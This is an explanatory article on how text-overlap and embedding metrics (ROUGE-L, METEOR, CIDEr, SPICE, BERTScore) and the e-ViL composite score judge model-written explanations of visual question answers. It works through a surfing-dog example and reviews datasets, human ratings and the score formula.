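# How well text-overlap and embedding metrics judge model-written explanations of visual answers

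## What an explanation of a visual answer is, and what makes it valid

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and replies in text. One of its standard tasks is visual question answering, in which it answers a question about a picture. Many such models also write a sentence or two justifying the answer. As a shortcut for judging these explanations, developers usually measure how closely they resemble a reference explanation, which a person wrote for the same picture and question. ROUGE-L, METEOR, CIDEr and SPICE count shared words, word sequences or parsed facts, while BERTScore compares neural-network vectors for the words. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) combines these five metrics into one score and multiplies it by the model's accuracy on the questions. Whether a high score indicates a good explanation depends on what "good" means and on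 the quality of the references.

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) ask their model "Is this a healthy meal?" about an image of a hot dog. The model answers "no", and its explanation mentions the hot dog and the toppings. When asked the same question about a different photograph, the model answers "yes" and mentions vegetables. Each explanation makes a claim about the picture that a reader can check, and offers it as a reason for the answer.

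### The three datasets and their references

The e-ViL benchmark draws on three datasets: VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR.

Park and colleagues built VQA-X from the questions and photographs in VQA, a large collection of open-ended questions about everyday pictures. Many VQA questions leave little to explain (why is the banana yellow?), so they selected questions that earlier annotations rated as requiring a person to be at least nine years old to answer. They also used pairs in which the same question has different answers for two similar photographs. *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an extended abstract on the same dataset, describes how annotators saw the image, question and answer and wrote the clause that would follow "because". VQA-X has 32,886 question-answer pairs over 28,180 images, with one reference explanation for each training item and three for each validation or test item. The references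 average just under nine words. Kayser and colleagues consider many of them trivial. For example, someone who knows that the woman in a picture is surfing can write "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" without seeing the picture.

e-SNLI-VE has a more tangled history. Its task is visual entailment, which Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, introduced. In place of a question the model receives a sentence, the hypothesis, and decides whether the image shows it to be true (entailment), shows it to be false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). Xie and colleagues started from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs whose first sentences were captions of photographs, and swapped each caption for its photograph. A photograph holds more than its caption does, so it often settles what the caption left open. In a sample of 535 items, Kayser and colleagues found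 38.6% of the neutral labels wrong. They had crowd workers relabel the neutral items in the validation and test sets.

The explanations come from another project, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), in which crowd workers read the original sentence pairs, highlighted the words that mattered for the label and wrote an explanation using those words. They were explaining the relation between two sentences, without a photograph. Even for that task, the error rate was 9.6% overall and nearly 20% on entailment pairs. After Kayser and colleagues paired the explanations with photographs, they judged 36% to be of low quality and only 42% to be both correct and relevant. They filtered out explanations that discussed wording ("synonym", "rephrasing"), items whose caption and hypothesis were nearly identical, and items whose several captions pointed to different labels. For the neutral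 validation and test items, they collected new explanations from workers who could see the image. They estimate that the filters cut the share of bad explanations in the training data from 35.7% to 25.2%. About 430,000 items remain, and their explanations average 12 to 13 words.

One example shows the kind of damage the merging did. *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020), which used an earlier release of the merged data, describes a photograph of a dog paired with the hypothesis that a dog plays with a tennis ball. The reference explains that jumping is how the dog plays. The word "jumping" comes from the caption, which the model never sees, and a model has no particular reason to build its explanation around it. More recently, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*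 (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) describes these references as not designed to be tightly grounded in the decision, and trains its own systems on 100,000 model-written replacements.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), introduced in the 2018 paper *From Recognition to Cognition*, contains 290,000 questions about intentions, moods and likely events in stills from 110,000 film scenes. One question is why a man in a diner is pointing at another customer. The answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes, and the explanation is that she is bringing food to the table and does not know whose order is whose. The same crowd worker wrote the question, answer and explanation with the help of captions from the film clip, so a reference explanation can rely on context that the still does not show. The designers made VCR a multiple-choice test, in which a model picks the right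 explanation out of four, because the metrics then used for generated text often scored incorrect machine-written sentences above correct human ones. Kayser and colleagues turned it into a writing task, with the correct option as the reference, and divided the public data into about 192,000 training, 21,000 validation and 26,500 test items.

### Fluency, similarity, truth, sufficiency, faithfulness

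People who call an explanation good may have any of several properties in mind, and these come apart easily.

Of the qualities that make an explanation valid, fluency matters least. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) point out in *ExCritique*, a study of tools for inspecting explanations, that a model may describe an image convincingly while missing the detail that decides the answer.

The five metrics compute an explanation's similarity to a reference, and an example from Kayser and colleagues shows the limits of this. Asked "Is the girl happy?", a person might justify "yes" by saying that she has a big smile on her face or that her team has just scored a goal. Both can be good reasons, but they share almost no words and differ in meaning, so even a better measure of paraphrase would give them a low similarity score. "Because she has a big hat on her head" repeats most of the smile sentence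 but does not justify the answer.

Camburu and colleagues had the same difficulty with text alone. They scored explanations with BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences. Human explanations scored 22.5 when each was compared with two other people's explanations of the same item, and their model's explanations scored 22.4 against the same two references. But when they read the model's explanations for the first 100 test items, only about 35% were correct among the items the model had labelled correctly. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for the task.

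Grounding is a separate criterion, met when the image supports what the explanation says about it. "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" is a good reason for the answer "surfing", but it is not grounded if the photograph shows a dog on the board. Such failures are not apparent from the wording. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images, and the models' descriptions of what they supposedly saw were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images.

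A true statement may still be a poor reason for an answer. For example, a cloudy sky does not establish that the sea is rough. An explanation is sufficient if it gives enough reason for the answer, though researchers do not all define sufficiency the same way. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) separates visual fidelity (whether the visual details are true) from contrastiveness (how far the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives). Hossain and colleagues add coverage of the visual concepts relevant to the question, since an explanation can be true and still leave out something that matters. Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts*, note that the field has no common definition of a "valid explanation". Under a workable definition, an explanation is valid if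 it is true of the image and sufficient for the answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Corrêa de Araújo and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. "There is snow" would be a faithful explanation of its answer "wolf" but a bad reason to believe it. An explanation can also give a sound reason that had nothing to do with the model's answer, which is harder to spot and may be common. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten recent vision-language models to assign genres to films from a poster and a plot summary, and to state what answer each input alone would have produced.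 According to the models' statements, the text was the single decisive input for 48.8% of films. When the researchers withheld each input in turn, the figure was 25.5%. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, edited the visual details that an explanation cited and checked whether the answer and the explanation changed to match. They also found substantial gaps in faithfulness.

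A similarity metric cannot fairly be faulted for missing what produced an answer, because a person who reads the explanation beside the photograph cannot see that either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023), a thesis built on the e-ViL datasets, argues that human ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes both from utility, which is whether an explanation helps its reader make a better decision. The fair test for a metric that compares two texts is validity.

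### How people rated the explanations

Kayser and colleagues used human judgement as their standard. Crowd workers first answered the question themselves, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. Each worker then read two explanations, the reference and one system's, without knowing which was which, and for each answered: "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" The options were yes (scored 1), weak yes (2/3), weak no (1/3) and no (0), the same four replies that Marasović and colleagues had used earlier. Each explanation's score is the average of three workers' ratings. For each system on each dataset, the researchers sampled 300 items that the system had answered correctly. Rating one system on one dataset cost between 108 and 117 dollars, which partly explains the appeal of automatic scores.

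The instructions are close to the definition of validity above. They told workers to overlook minor grammatical errors and to treat an explanation that merely restates the answer as invalid. They also recommended that workers think of their own explanation before reading the others, then judge the others against it. This probably made workers more careful, but it may also have led them to give low marks to some explanations with good reasons they hadn't thought of.

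A single rating mixes truth with sufficiency, so workers could also mark an explanation as insufficient to justify the answer, incorrect about the image, or nonsensical ("a man cannot be a man"). On each of the three datasets, they marked between 20% and 21% of the systems' explanations as incorrect about the image. The share marked as insufficient varied far more, from 15.4% on VQA-X to 28.7% on e-SNLI-VE and 31.2% on VCR.

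The workers did not know which explanation was the reference, so their ratings also show how good the references are.

| Dataset | Yes | Weak yes | Weak no | No | Yes or weak yes | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 66.3% | 25.1% | 4.5% | 4.1% | 91.4% | 84.5 |
| VCR | 51.3% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 87.9% | 77.3 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 55.1% | 27.7% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 82.8% | 76.2 |

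About one in six ratings of e-SNLI-VE reference explanations was a "no" or a "weak no", and barely half of the ratings on VCR were a plain "yes". A metric that rewards similarity to these references therefore sometimes rewards similarity to a bad explanation. Some of the problem comes from the task rather than careless writing. When three of the e-ViL researchers labelled 100 e-SNLI-VE items, all three agreed on only 54. They often disagreed because the label depended on a subjective judgment, such as whether a face looked sad or a street looked crowded.

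Researchers often compare an automatic score with ratings like these using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the same items. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and -1 means the reverse order. The correlation depends only on the order of the items, not on the size of the gaps between them.

### The systems behind the ratings

The four systems that Kayser and colleagues tested date from 2018 to 2021. PJ-X comes from Park and colleagues, and FME is a 2019 model by Wu and Mooney. RVT, from Marasović and colleagues, passes a list of detected objects to GPT-2, an early language model. Kayser and colleagues built the fourth, e-UG, which gives GPT-2 a richer encoding of the image. The systems' explanations are short and sometimes absurd. For a street scene with the hypothesis that people are flying kites at the beach, PJ-X produced "People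 cannot be flying and flying at the same time." Workers rated the references above all four systems' explanations.

Current models write longer and far more fluent explanations. Even Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, averaged 26 to 31 words when explaining its answers to text questions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), about three times the length of a VQA-X reference. We can also no longer assume that the human explanation is better. For *ChartQA-X* (2025), a dataset of explanations for questions about charts, five people chose between human and model-written explanations without knowing the source, and about 68 of the 100 they preferred came from a model. Their main complaint about those they rejected was that some were extremely long.

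## What each metric counts, worked through on one example

Consider again the photograph of a surfing dog, with the question "What activity is this?" and the answer "surfing". Suppose that the dataset has one reference explanation for it, and that two models each write a candidate, which is the usual word for the text to be scored:

- Reference: "there is a dog riding a surfboard on a wave"
- False candidate: "there is a person riding a surfboard on a wave"
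- Valid candidate: "the animal is standing on a board in the surf"

Each sentence has ten words to keep the arithmetic simple. The false candidate gets the rider wrong. The valid candidate describes the photograph correctly, and an animal standing on a board in the surf is enough to justify the answer "surfing". Anyone who could see the picture would prefer the valid candidate, but all five metrics score the false one higher under the assumptions set out below.

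Researchers developed all five metrics for text other than explanations. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) traces METEOR to machine translation, the ROUGE family to summarisation, CIDEr and SPICE to image captioning, and BERTScore to translation and captioning. Explanation is not among the seven tasks it covers. Researchers still use such metrics to evaluate explanations. For example, *AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies ROUGE-L, METEOR and BLEU to models' accounts of why a video's sound and picture conflict.

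### ROUGE-L: words in the same order

Lin and Och (2004), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, proposed ROUGE-L as a measure of translations. It starts from the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. Two ratios follow from its length. Recall is the share of the reference that the candidate recovers, and precision is the share of the candidate that has a counterpart in the reference. ROUGE-L is a weighted mean of the two, known as an F-score:

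- Recall R = LCS / number of words in the reference
- Precision P = LCS / number of words in the candidate
- ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. When the two texts are equally long, R equals P and β makes no difference.

The false candidate shares nine words with the reference in the same order, everything except "person", so recall and precision are both 9/10 and ROUGE-L is 0.90. The valid candidate shares only "is", "on" and "a", so it scores 0.30.

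Lin and Och chose subsequences because simple counts of shared words can miss who did what to whom. For the reference "police killed the gunman", a version of BLEU that counts single words and pairs gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.50. But word order helps only when the error changes it. Replacing the dog with a person also changes who did what, but leaves the other nine words in place. Every word also has the same weight, so a candidate that kept the dog but wrote "the wave" for "a wave" would also score 0.90.

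### METEOR: aligned words, with stems and synonyms

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) also wanted a better measure of translations, and their metric, METEOR, can match words that aren't identical. It first aligns the two sentences, pairing each word with at most one word in the other sentence. The first pass pairs identical words, the second pairs words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), and the third pairs synonyms listed in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. If several alignments have equally many pairs, METEOR keeps the one with the fewest crossings when lines are drawn between paired words.

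Precision and recall are then the shares of each sentence's words that have a partner. METEOR combines them with most of the weight on recall, and subtracts a penalty for fragmentation. To compute the penalty, it groups the matched words into chunks, which are stretches that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences:

- F = 10 × P × R / (R + 9 × P)
- Penalty = 0.5 × (number of chunks / number of matched words)³
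- METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

In the false candidate, nine words match, so P, R and F are all 0.90. The matching words form two chunks, "there is a" and "riding a surfboard on a wave", so the penalty is 0.5 × (2/9)³, about 0.005, and the score is 0.895. In the valid candidate, three words match, in the chunks "is" and "on a". F is 0.30, the penalty is 0.5 × (2/3)³, about 0.15, and the score is 0.256.

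The synonym pass does little for the valid candidate, because "animal" is a broader term than "dog" and "board" a broader term than "surfboard". It could even wrongly match "surf" with "surfboard", since METEOR accepts any two words that share a sense, and these can mean the same thing as verbs. That match would raise the score to about 0.32. The three genuine matches are also uncertain because all are function words. Banerjee and Lavie mention that the pass for identical words skips function words, although their worked example counts them. If the pass does skip them, the valid candidate has no identical matches.

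The heavy weight on recall came from evidence about translation. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, recall alone had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with human ratings, compared with 0.75 for precision. Pearson correlation measures how nearly two sets of scores lie on a straight line. Recall suits translation because a translator should convey everything in the source sentence, so a good reference contains roughly what every good translation contains. But a reference explanation gives the reason one person chose, and a good explanation that gives a different reason may leave most of it out.

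Overlap metrics can also favor near-copies with the wrong meaning in translation. In an example from Sai and colleagues, a French speaker calls the grapefruit their best-loved fruit. One English translation differs from the reference only in using "expensive" instead of "loved". A much better translation, which uses "favorite" and "beloved", overlaps less with the reference.

### CIDEr: rare wording counts for more

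The two metrics described so far give "dog" no more weight than "there". *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), a metric for image captions, is designed to measure how closely a caption resembles the way most people describe a picture. It gives less weight to words that appear in the captions of many pictures, because they do little to distinguish one picture from another.

CIDEr reduces words to their stems and lists the n-grams in each sentence, which are sequences of n consecutive words, for n from one to four. Each n-gram receives a weight:

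- Weight = (its count / count of all n-grams in the sentence) × log(number of images / number of images whose references contain it)

For each length n, the weights of a sentence's n-grams form a vector. CIDEr takes the cosine between the candidate's vector and each reference's vector. The cosine is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions and 0 when the two sentences share no n-gram with nonzero weight. CIDEr averages the cosines over the references, then over the four lengths.

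The outcome depends on how common the words are, so some frequencies have to be assumed. Take a dataset of 1,000 images with these counts (logarithms are to base 10, and the base does not affect the cosine):

| Words | Images whose references contain them | Log weight |
|---|---|---|
| there, is, a, an, on, the, in | 1,000 | 0 |
| person, riding, standing | 100 | 1 |
| dog, surfboard, wave, animal, board, surf | 10 | 2 |

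For single words, the false candidate and the reference share "riding", "surfboard" and "wave". The products of their weights sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The reference vector has length √13 and the candidate's √10, so the cosine is 9/√130, or 0.79. Without the rarity weights it would be 0.94. The wrong noun lowers the cosine more when the right one is rarer. If "dog" occurred with 100 images, the cosine would be 0.90, and if it occurred with only one, it would be 0.67.

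Longer n-grams lower the score further, since one wrong word changes every sequence that includes it. Here, two of the nine word pairs, three of the eight triples and four of the seven four-word sequences no longer match. If all sequences of a given length are equally rare, the cosines are 0.78, 0.63 and 0.43. Averaging these with the 0.79 for single words gives the false candidate a CIDEr score of 0.66, well below its 0.90 on ROUGE-L.

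The valid candidate loses even more. Its three shared words, "is", "on" and "a", now have no weight, so its single-word cosine is 0. The only longer match is "on a", so the cosine is 0.11 for pairs and 0 for longer sequences, and the average is 0.03. Giving these words little credit is reasonable, but CIDEr has no synonym step, so almost nothing else in the valid candidate matches the reference.

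### SPICE: facts parsed from the sentence

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues argued in *SPICE* (2016) that shared n-grams are neither necessary nor sufficient for two captions to mean the same thing. In one of their examples, captions of a girl on a tennis court and a giraffe in a field both contain "standing on top of a", which is enough for a high n-gram score. In another, two captions of the same photograph have no words in common, though one describes a pot of diced veggies and the other a pan of chopped vegetables.

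SPICE compares the facts in the candidate explanation with those in the reference. A parser works out the grammar of each sentence, and rules turn the result into a scene graph, a diagram of the objects mentioned, their attributes and the relations between them. Each object, attribute or relation counts as one fact. Two facts match if their corresponding parts are forms of the same word or WordNet synonyms. Precision (P) is the share of the candidate's facts that match, recall (R) is the share of the reference's facts that match, and the SPICE score is 2PR / (P + R).

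A plausible parse of the three sentences is:

| Sentence | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | dog, surfboard, wave | none | dog rides surfboard; surfboard on wave |
| False candidate | person, surfboard, wave | none | person rides surfboard; surfboard on wave |
| Valid candidate | animal, board, surf | animal is standing | animal on board; board in surf |

Three of the false candidate's five facts match, so its score is 0.60. SPICE gives no partial credit for a relation with one wrong element, so the wrong noun makes two facts fail, the object and the riding relation. If the parser attached "on a wave" to the rider instead of the surfboard, a third fact would fail and the score would drop to 0.40. None of the valid candidate's six facts match, so its score is 0. An accidental match between "surf" and "surfboard" would raise it to 0.18.

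The approach worked well on captions. Anderson and colleagues tested it on the 15 systems entered in a 2015 captioning contest on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and included human captions as a sixteenth entry. The Pearson correlation between an entry's SPICE score and the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a human one was 0.88, compared with 0.53 for METEOR, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.15 for ROUGE-L. SPICE was the only metric to rank the human captions first. METEOR ranked them fourth and CIDEr seventh. SPICE's advantage nearly disappeared for individual captions. On one collection, its agreement with people's ordering was 0.45 by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, compared with 0.44 for CIDEr and 0.73 between two people.

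### BERTScore: nearest neighbours among word vectors

The synonym lists in METEOR and SPICE leave out most of the ways two phrases can be close in meaning. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore measures how similar words are rather than whether they match. A neural network trained on large amounts of text, usually RoBERTa for English, converts each sentence into vectors, one for every word or piece of a word. Each vector depends on the surrounding sentence. The metric then computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every reference word and every candidate word. It greedily matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, even if that word has already been matched.

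- Recall = average, over the reference's words, of each word's highest similarity to any word in the candidate
- Precision = average, over the candidate's words, of each word's highest similarity to any word in the reference
- BERTScore F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table below runs these steps on the content words alone. The similarities are invented for illustration, and a real network would give others.

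| Reference word | person | riding | surfboard | wave | animal | standing | board | surf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| riding | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| surfboard | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| wave | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The first four columns belong to the false candidate. Recall averages the highest values in each row (0.80, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.97). Precision averages the highest values in each column, which here are the same four numbers, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.925.

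The last four columns show the valid candidate. The best matches for the reference's words score 0.85, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.78, which average to a recall of 0.795. When the candidate's words are matched to the reference instead, "surf" is closer to "surfboard" than to "wave", so the scores are 0.85, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.82, which average to a precision of 0.805. F1 is 0.80.

The valid candidate now gets credit for "animal" and "board", and the gap in scores is much smaller than under the other metrics. The false candidate still scores higher because three of its four content words match the reference exactly, and its one wrong word is plausibly close to the right one. "Person" and "dog" both name living things, and both come just before "riding a surfboard" in these sentences, which may bring their contextual vectors closer together.

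Two options change the numbers without changing this order. The first weights words by rarity, as CIDEr does. With the weights assumed earlier, the false candidate's recall would fall only from 0.925 to 0.92, since "person" is still fairly similar to "dog". The second rescales the scores. Cosines between such vectors tend to fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues measure the average score b of randomly paired sentences and report (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.70, rescaling would widen the gap between the two candidates by changing their scores from 0.925 and 0.80 to 0.75 and 0.33.

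Zhang and colleagues also tested the metrics on sentence pairs similar to the surfing example. The sentences in each pair share nearly all their words but may or may not mean the same thing, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scores higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.50. ROUGE-L reached 0.54, METEOR 0.53 and BERTScore F1 0.69. Shared words mislead BERTScore less than the other metrics, but it still gets almost a third of these comparisons wrong.

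Zhang and colleagues' captioning results give some reason for caution about F1, the form that *e-ViL* uses. Across twelve captioning systems, the correlation with human judgement was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. Twelve systems are too few to be conclusive, but Zhang and colleagues recommend F1 mainly for translation, and explanations of pictures have at least as much in common with captions as with translations.

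### What happens to a longer explanation

Suppose one of today's wordier models writes a valid 60-word explanation of the surfing dog. It repeats the ten-word reference verbatim, then uses the other 50 words to accurately describe the dog's stance, the spray and the leash on its leg.

ROUGE-L recall is then 1 and precision is 10/60. With β = 1.2, a common setting in captioning software, the score is 2.44 × 0.167 / (1 + 1.44 × 0.167), or about 0.33. METEOR gives a higher score because it weights recall more heavily. Its F is 0.67, and the penalty is negligible because all ten matched words are in a single chunk.

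CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr with an explicit length penalty. Vedantam and colleagues noticed that a system could raise its CIDEr score by repeating likely words over a long sentence. In CIDEr-D they dropped the stemming, capped the credit for repeated n-grams, multiplied each comparison with a reference by exp(−d²/72), where d is the difference in word count, and multiplied the whole score by 10. A difference of six words leaves 61% of the score, and 20 words leaves 0.4%. For the 60-word explanation, d is 50 and the factor is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the score is effectively zero.

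The SPICE and BERTScore values again depend on assumptions. If the long explanation parses into 30 facts, including all five from the reference, SPICE is 0.29. If the ten shared words have a similarity of 0.97 and the other fifty average 0.60 with their closest matches, BERTScore is 0.79.

| Metric | False, 10 words | Valid, 10 words | Valid, 60 words, containing the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
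| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| METEOR (2005 settings) | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| CIDEr (CIDEr-D for the long text) | 0.66 | 0.03 | about 0 |
| SPICE | 0.60 | 0 | 0.29 |
| BERTScore F1 (illustrative) | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In every row, the short false explanation scores better than the long true one. Anderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in the COCO caption contest, where systems whose captions people rated as more detailed tended to have lower ROUGE-L scores (a correlation of −0.55). METEOR and CIDEr scores had no clear relation to detail, and SPICE scores tended to rise with it (a correlation of 0.46).

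A length penalty depends on how much the reference's author happened to write. A 60-word explanation scored against a ten-word reference gets the same deduction whether the question needed 60 words or only ten. One could defend the penalty as a preference for brevity, but that is a matter of style, separate from whether the explanation is true and sufficient.

### What the formulas leave out

Each of the five metrics computes its score from the candidate and the references. Some also use fixed resources such as word counts, a lexicon, a parser or a neural network. None takes the image, the question or the answer as an input, so changing any of these doesn't affect the score if the texts stay the same.

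Suppose someone swaps the photograph for one of a human surfer and leaves the texts alone. The swap makes the false candidate true and the reference false. ROUGE-L is still 0.90, and the other four scores don't change either.

The same goes for sufficiency. If the question about the dog photograph is "Is a human riding the wave?" and the answer is "no", the reference is a good reason for that answer. The false candidate now supports "yes", but its scores don't change.

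Anderson and colleagues write that for SPICE "the image is disregarded", and Sai and colleagues class all five metrics as "context-free", meaning that they compare a text only with its references and never with the input it responds to. Vedantam and colleagues also left the image out when they collected human judgments to validate CIDEr. They showed people three sentences and asked which of two was more similar to the third. Some participants remarked that they had imagined the scene. The researchers were deliberately measuring resemblance, having observed that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like".

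Other automatic metrics need not share this limit of the five formulas. Zhang and colleagues include in their captioning comparison a metric called LEIC, which takes the image as an input and had the highest correlation with human judgement, at 0.94. Its developers had trained it on captions from the same collection to tell whether a person wrote a caption. Anderson and colleagues point out that SPICE could in principle compare a caption with a scene graph that people drew from the photograph, but they left this for later work.

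In their current form, the five metrics use information about the photograph only if it appears in the reference, so they can't check details the reference leaves out. If a candidate adds that the surfboard is red, ROUGE-L drops by the same small amount whether the board is red or blue.

### When references can stand in for the image

The defence of these metrics is that the writer of a reference looked at the photograph, the question and the answer, so the reference contains a judgement about what is true and what is enough to justify the answer. A single reference records only one such judgement, but many varied references might cover most of the good reasons, and an explanation that resembled none of them would then probably be a bad one.

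The surfing example bears this out to a degree. Add a second reference, "an animal is standing on a board in the surf", and keep all the earlier assumptions:

| Metric | False, one reference | Valid, one reference | False, two references | Valid, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| METEOR | 0.895 | 0.256 | 0.895 | 0.899 |
| CIDEr | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
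| SPICE | 0.60 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The valid candidate now ties on ROUGE-L and scores higher on the other three metrics. It would probably score higher on BERTScore too, since all four of its content words now appear in the reference.

The size of the change depends on how each metric handles several references. METEOR and BERTScore use the score from the best-matching reference, and ROUGE-L uses the highest recall and the highest precision. A new reference can therefore raise these scores but never lower them, so the false candidate keeps its 0.90 as long as the sentence it nearly copies is in the set. CIDEr averages over the references, and SPICE merges their facts into a single graph, so the false candidate's score falls on both. So do the scores of good explanations that give only one of several reasons. Suppose three references give three unrelated reasons, each with five facts, and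 a candidate copies one reference word for word. It scores 1 or almost 1 on ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERTScore, but only 0.50 on SPICE and about 0.33 on CIDEr.

There is evidence from captions that more references help. Vedantam and colleagues collected 120 descriptions for each of 50 photographs and checked how often a metric and people picked the same caption from a pair. For ROUGE on single words, agreement rose from 63% with one reference to 77% with five, and kept rising until about 50. In a larger test with 48 references, CIDEr reached 84%. BLEU on single words got worse as references were added, which the researchers attributed to a greater chance of matching a poor one. That would be a concern for explanations too, because people rated many of the existing references as inadequate. People in the study also judged which caption was more similar to the references, so the results show that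 more references improve the measurement of similarity, but not whether similarity indicates validity.

That step is easier for captions than for explanations. Vedantam and colleagues asked their writers for descriptions that other people would be likely to give, and descriptions of one scene tend to be similar. Valid reasons for one answer may differ, as the happy girl's smile and her team's goal do. Explanations therefore probably need more references than captions to cover the valid reasons, but they have fewer. SPICE's correlation of 0.88 was obtained with 40 references per photograph, while VQA-X has three for each test item and VCR has one.

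## How the e-ViL composite score is built and what moves it

Papers on visual explanations use the symbol S_E for two different numbers. The benchmark's main S_E is the average of the crowd workers' ratings. The other combines the five automatic metrics, and many later papers report only that one.

Kayser and colleagues define three scores for each system on each dataset:

- S_T, the task score, is the accuracy of the system's answers.
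- S_E, the explanation score, is the average score of its explanations on the items it answered correctly.
- S_O, the overall score, is S_T × S_E.

The definition allows either people or a metric to score the explanations. Kayser and colleagues used people for their main results because they considered the existing metrics too limited, and put the automatic version in an appendix. The two versions give very different numbers for their own system, e-UG:

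| Dataset | S_T | Human S_E | Human S_O | Automatic S_E | Automatic S_O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 36.5 |
| e-SNLI-VE | 79.5 | 68.9 | 54.8 | 45.3 | 36.0 |
| VCR | 69.8 | 65.1 | 45.5 | 27.6 | 19.3 |

A human S_E of 67 would mean that the average rating was a "weak yes". An automatic S_E of 45 has no such reading.

### From a tuning aid to a reported result

Kayser and colleagues introduced the automatic score to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. For e-UG they tried all 27 combinations of three batch sizes, three learning rates and three ways of combining the training losses. Having people judge every combination on VQA-X alone would have cost about $3,000, at more than $100 per round of ratings. They instead used the automatic score to pick the best combination on VQA-X and reused that combination for the other datasets.

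Choosing among versions of one system does not require a very reliable score. Their explanations probably have a similar length and style, and a poor choice only makes the system somewhat worse than it could have been. The score must be much more reliable to compare systems from different research groups.

*Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) stays close to the original purpose. It recommends automatic metrics for inexpensive comparisons, such as choosing hyperparameters. It uses BERTScore to decide which version of its model to evaluate further, then reports human ratings. Ambsdorf went further and used METEOR and BERTScore as a proxy for the human explanation score.

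Whitehouse, Weyde and Madhyastha (2023) reported the automatic S_E and S_O in *Towards a Unified Model for Generating Answers and Explanations*. Their model, UMAE, can write an answer and an explanation together, and they describe its explanation score on VCR as a new state of the art, though they name the lack of human judgement as a limitation. In a later thesis, *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Whitehouse (2024) gives the automatic formula as e-ViL's definition of S_E, which shows how easily the automatic score is confused with the human one. Whitehouse also concedes that human evaluation may be the ultimate criterion but does not scale.

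### The formula

The automatic S_E takes two steps, both of which use a harmonic mean: the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

- NGRAMScore = 4 / (1/ROUGE-L + 1/METEOR + 1/CIDEr + 1/SPICE)
- Automatic S_E = 2 / (1/NGRAMScore + 1/BERTScore F1)

The name NGRAMScore is loose, since SPICE compares parsed facts. On VQA-X, e-UG scores 45.7 on ROUGE-L, 22.1 on METEOR, 74.1 on CIDEr, 20.1 on SPICE and 87.0 on BERTScore. The calculation is then:

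- NGRAMScore = 4 / (0.0219 + 0.0452 + 0.0135 + 0.0498) = 30.7
- Automatic S_E = 2 / (0.0326 + 0.0115) = 45.4
- Automatic S_O = 0.805 × 45.4 = 36.5

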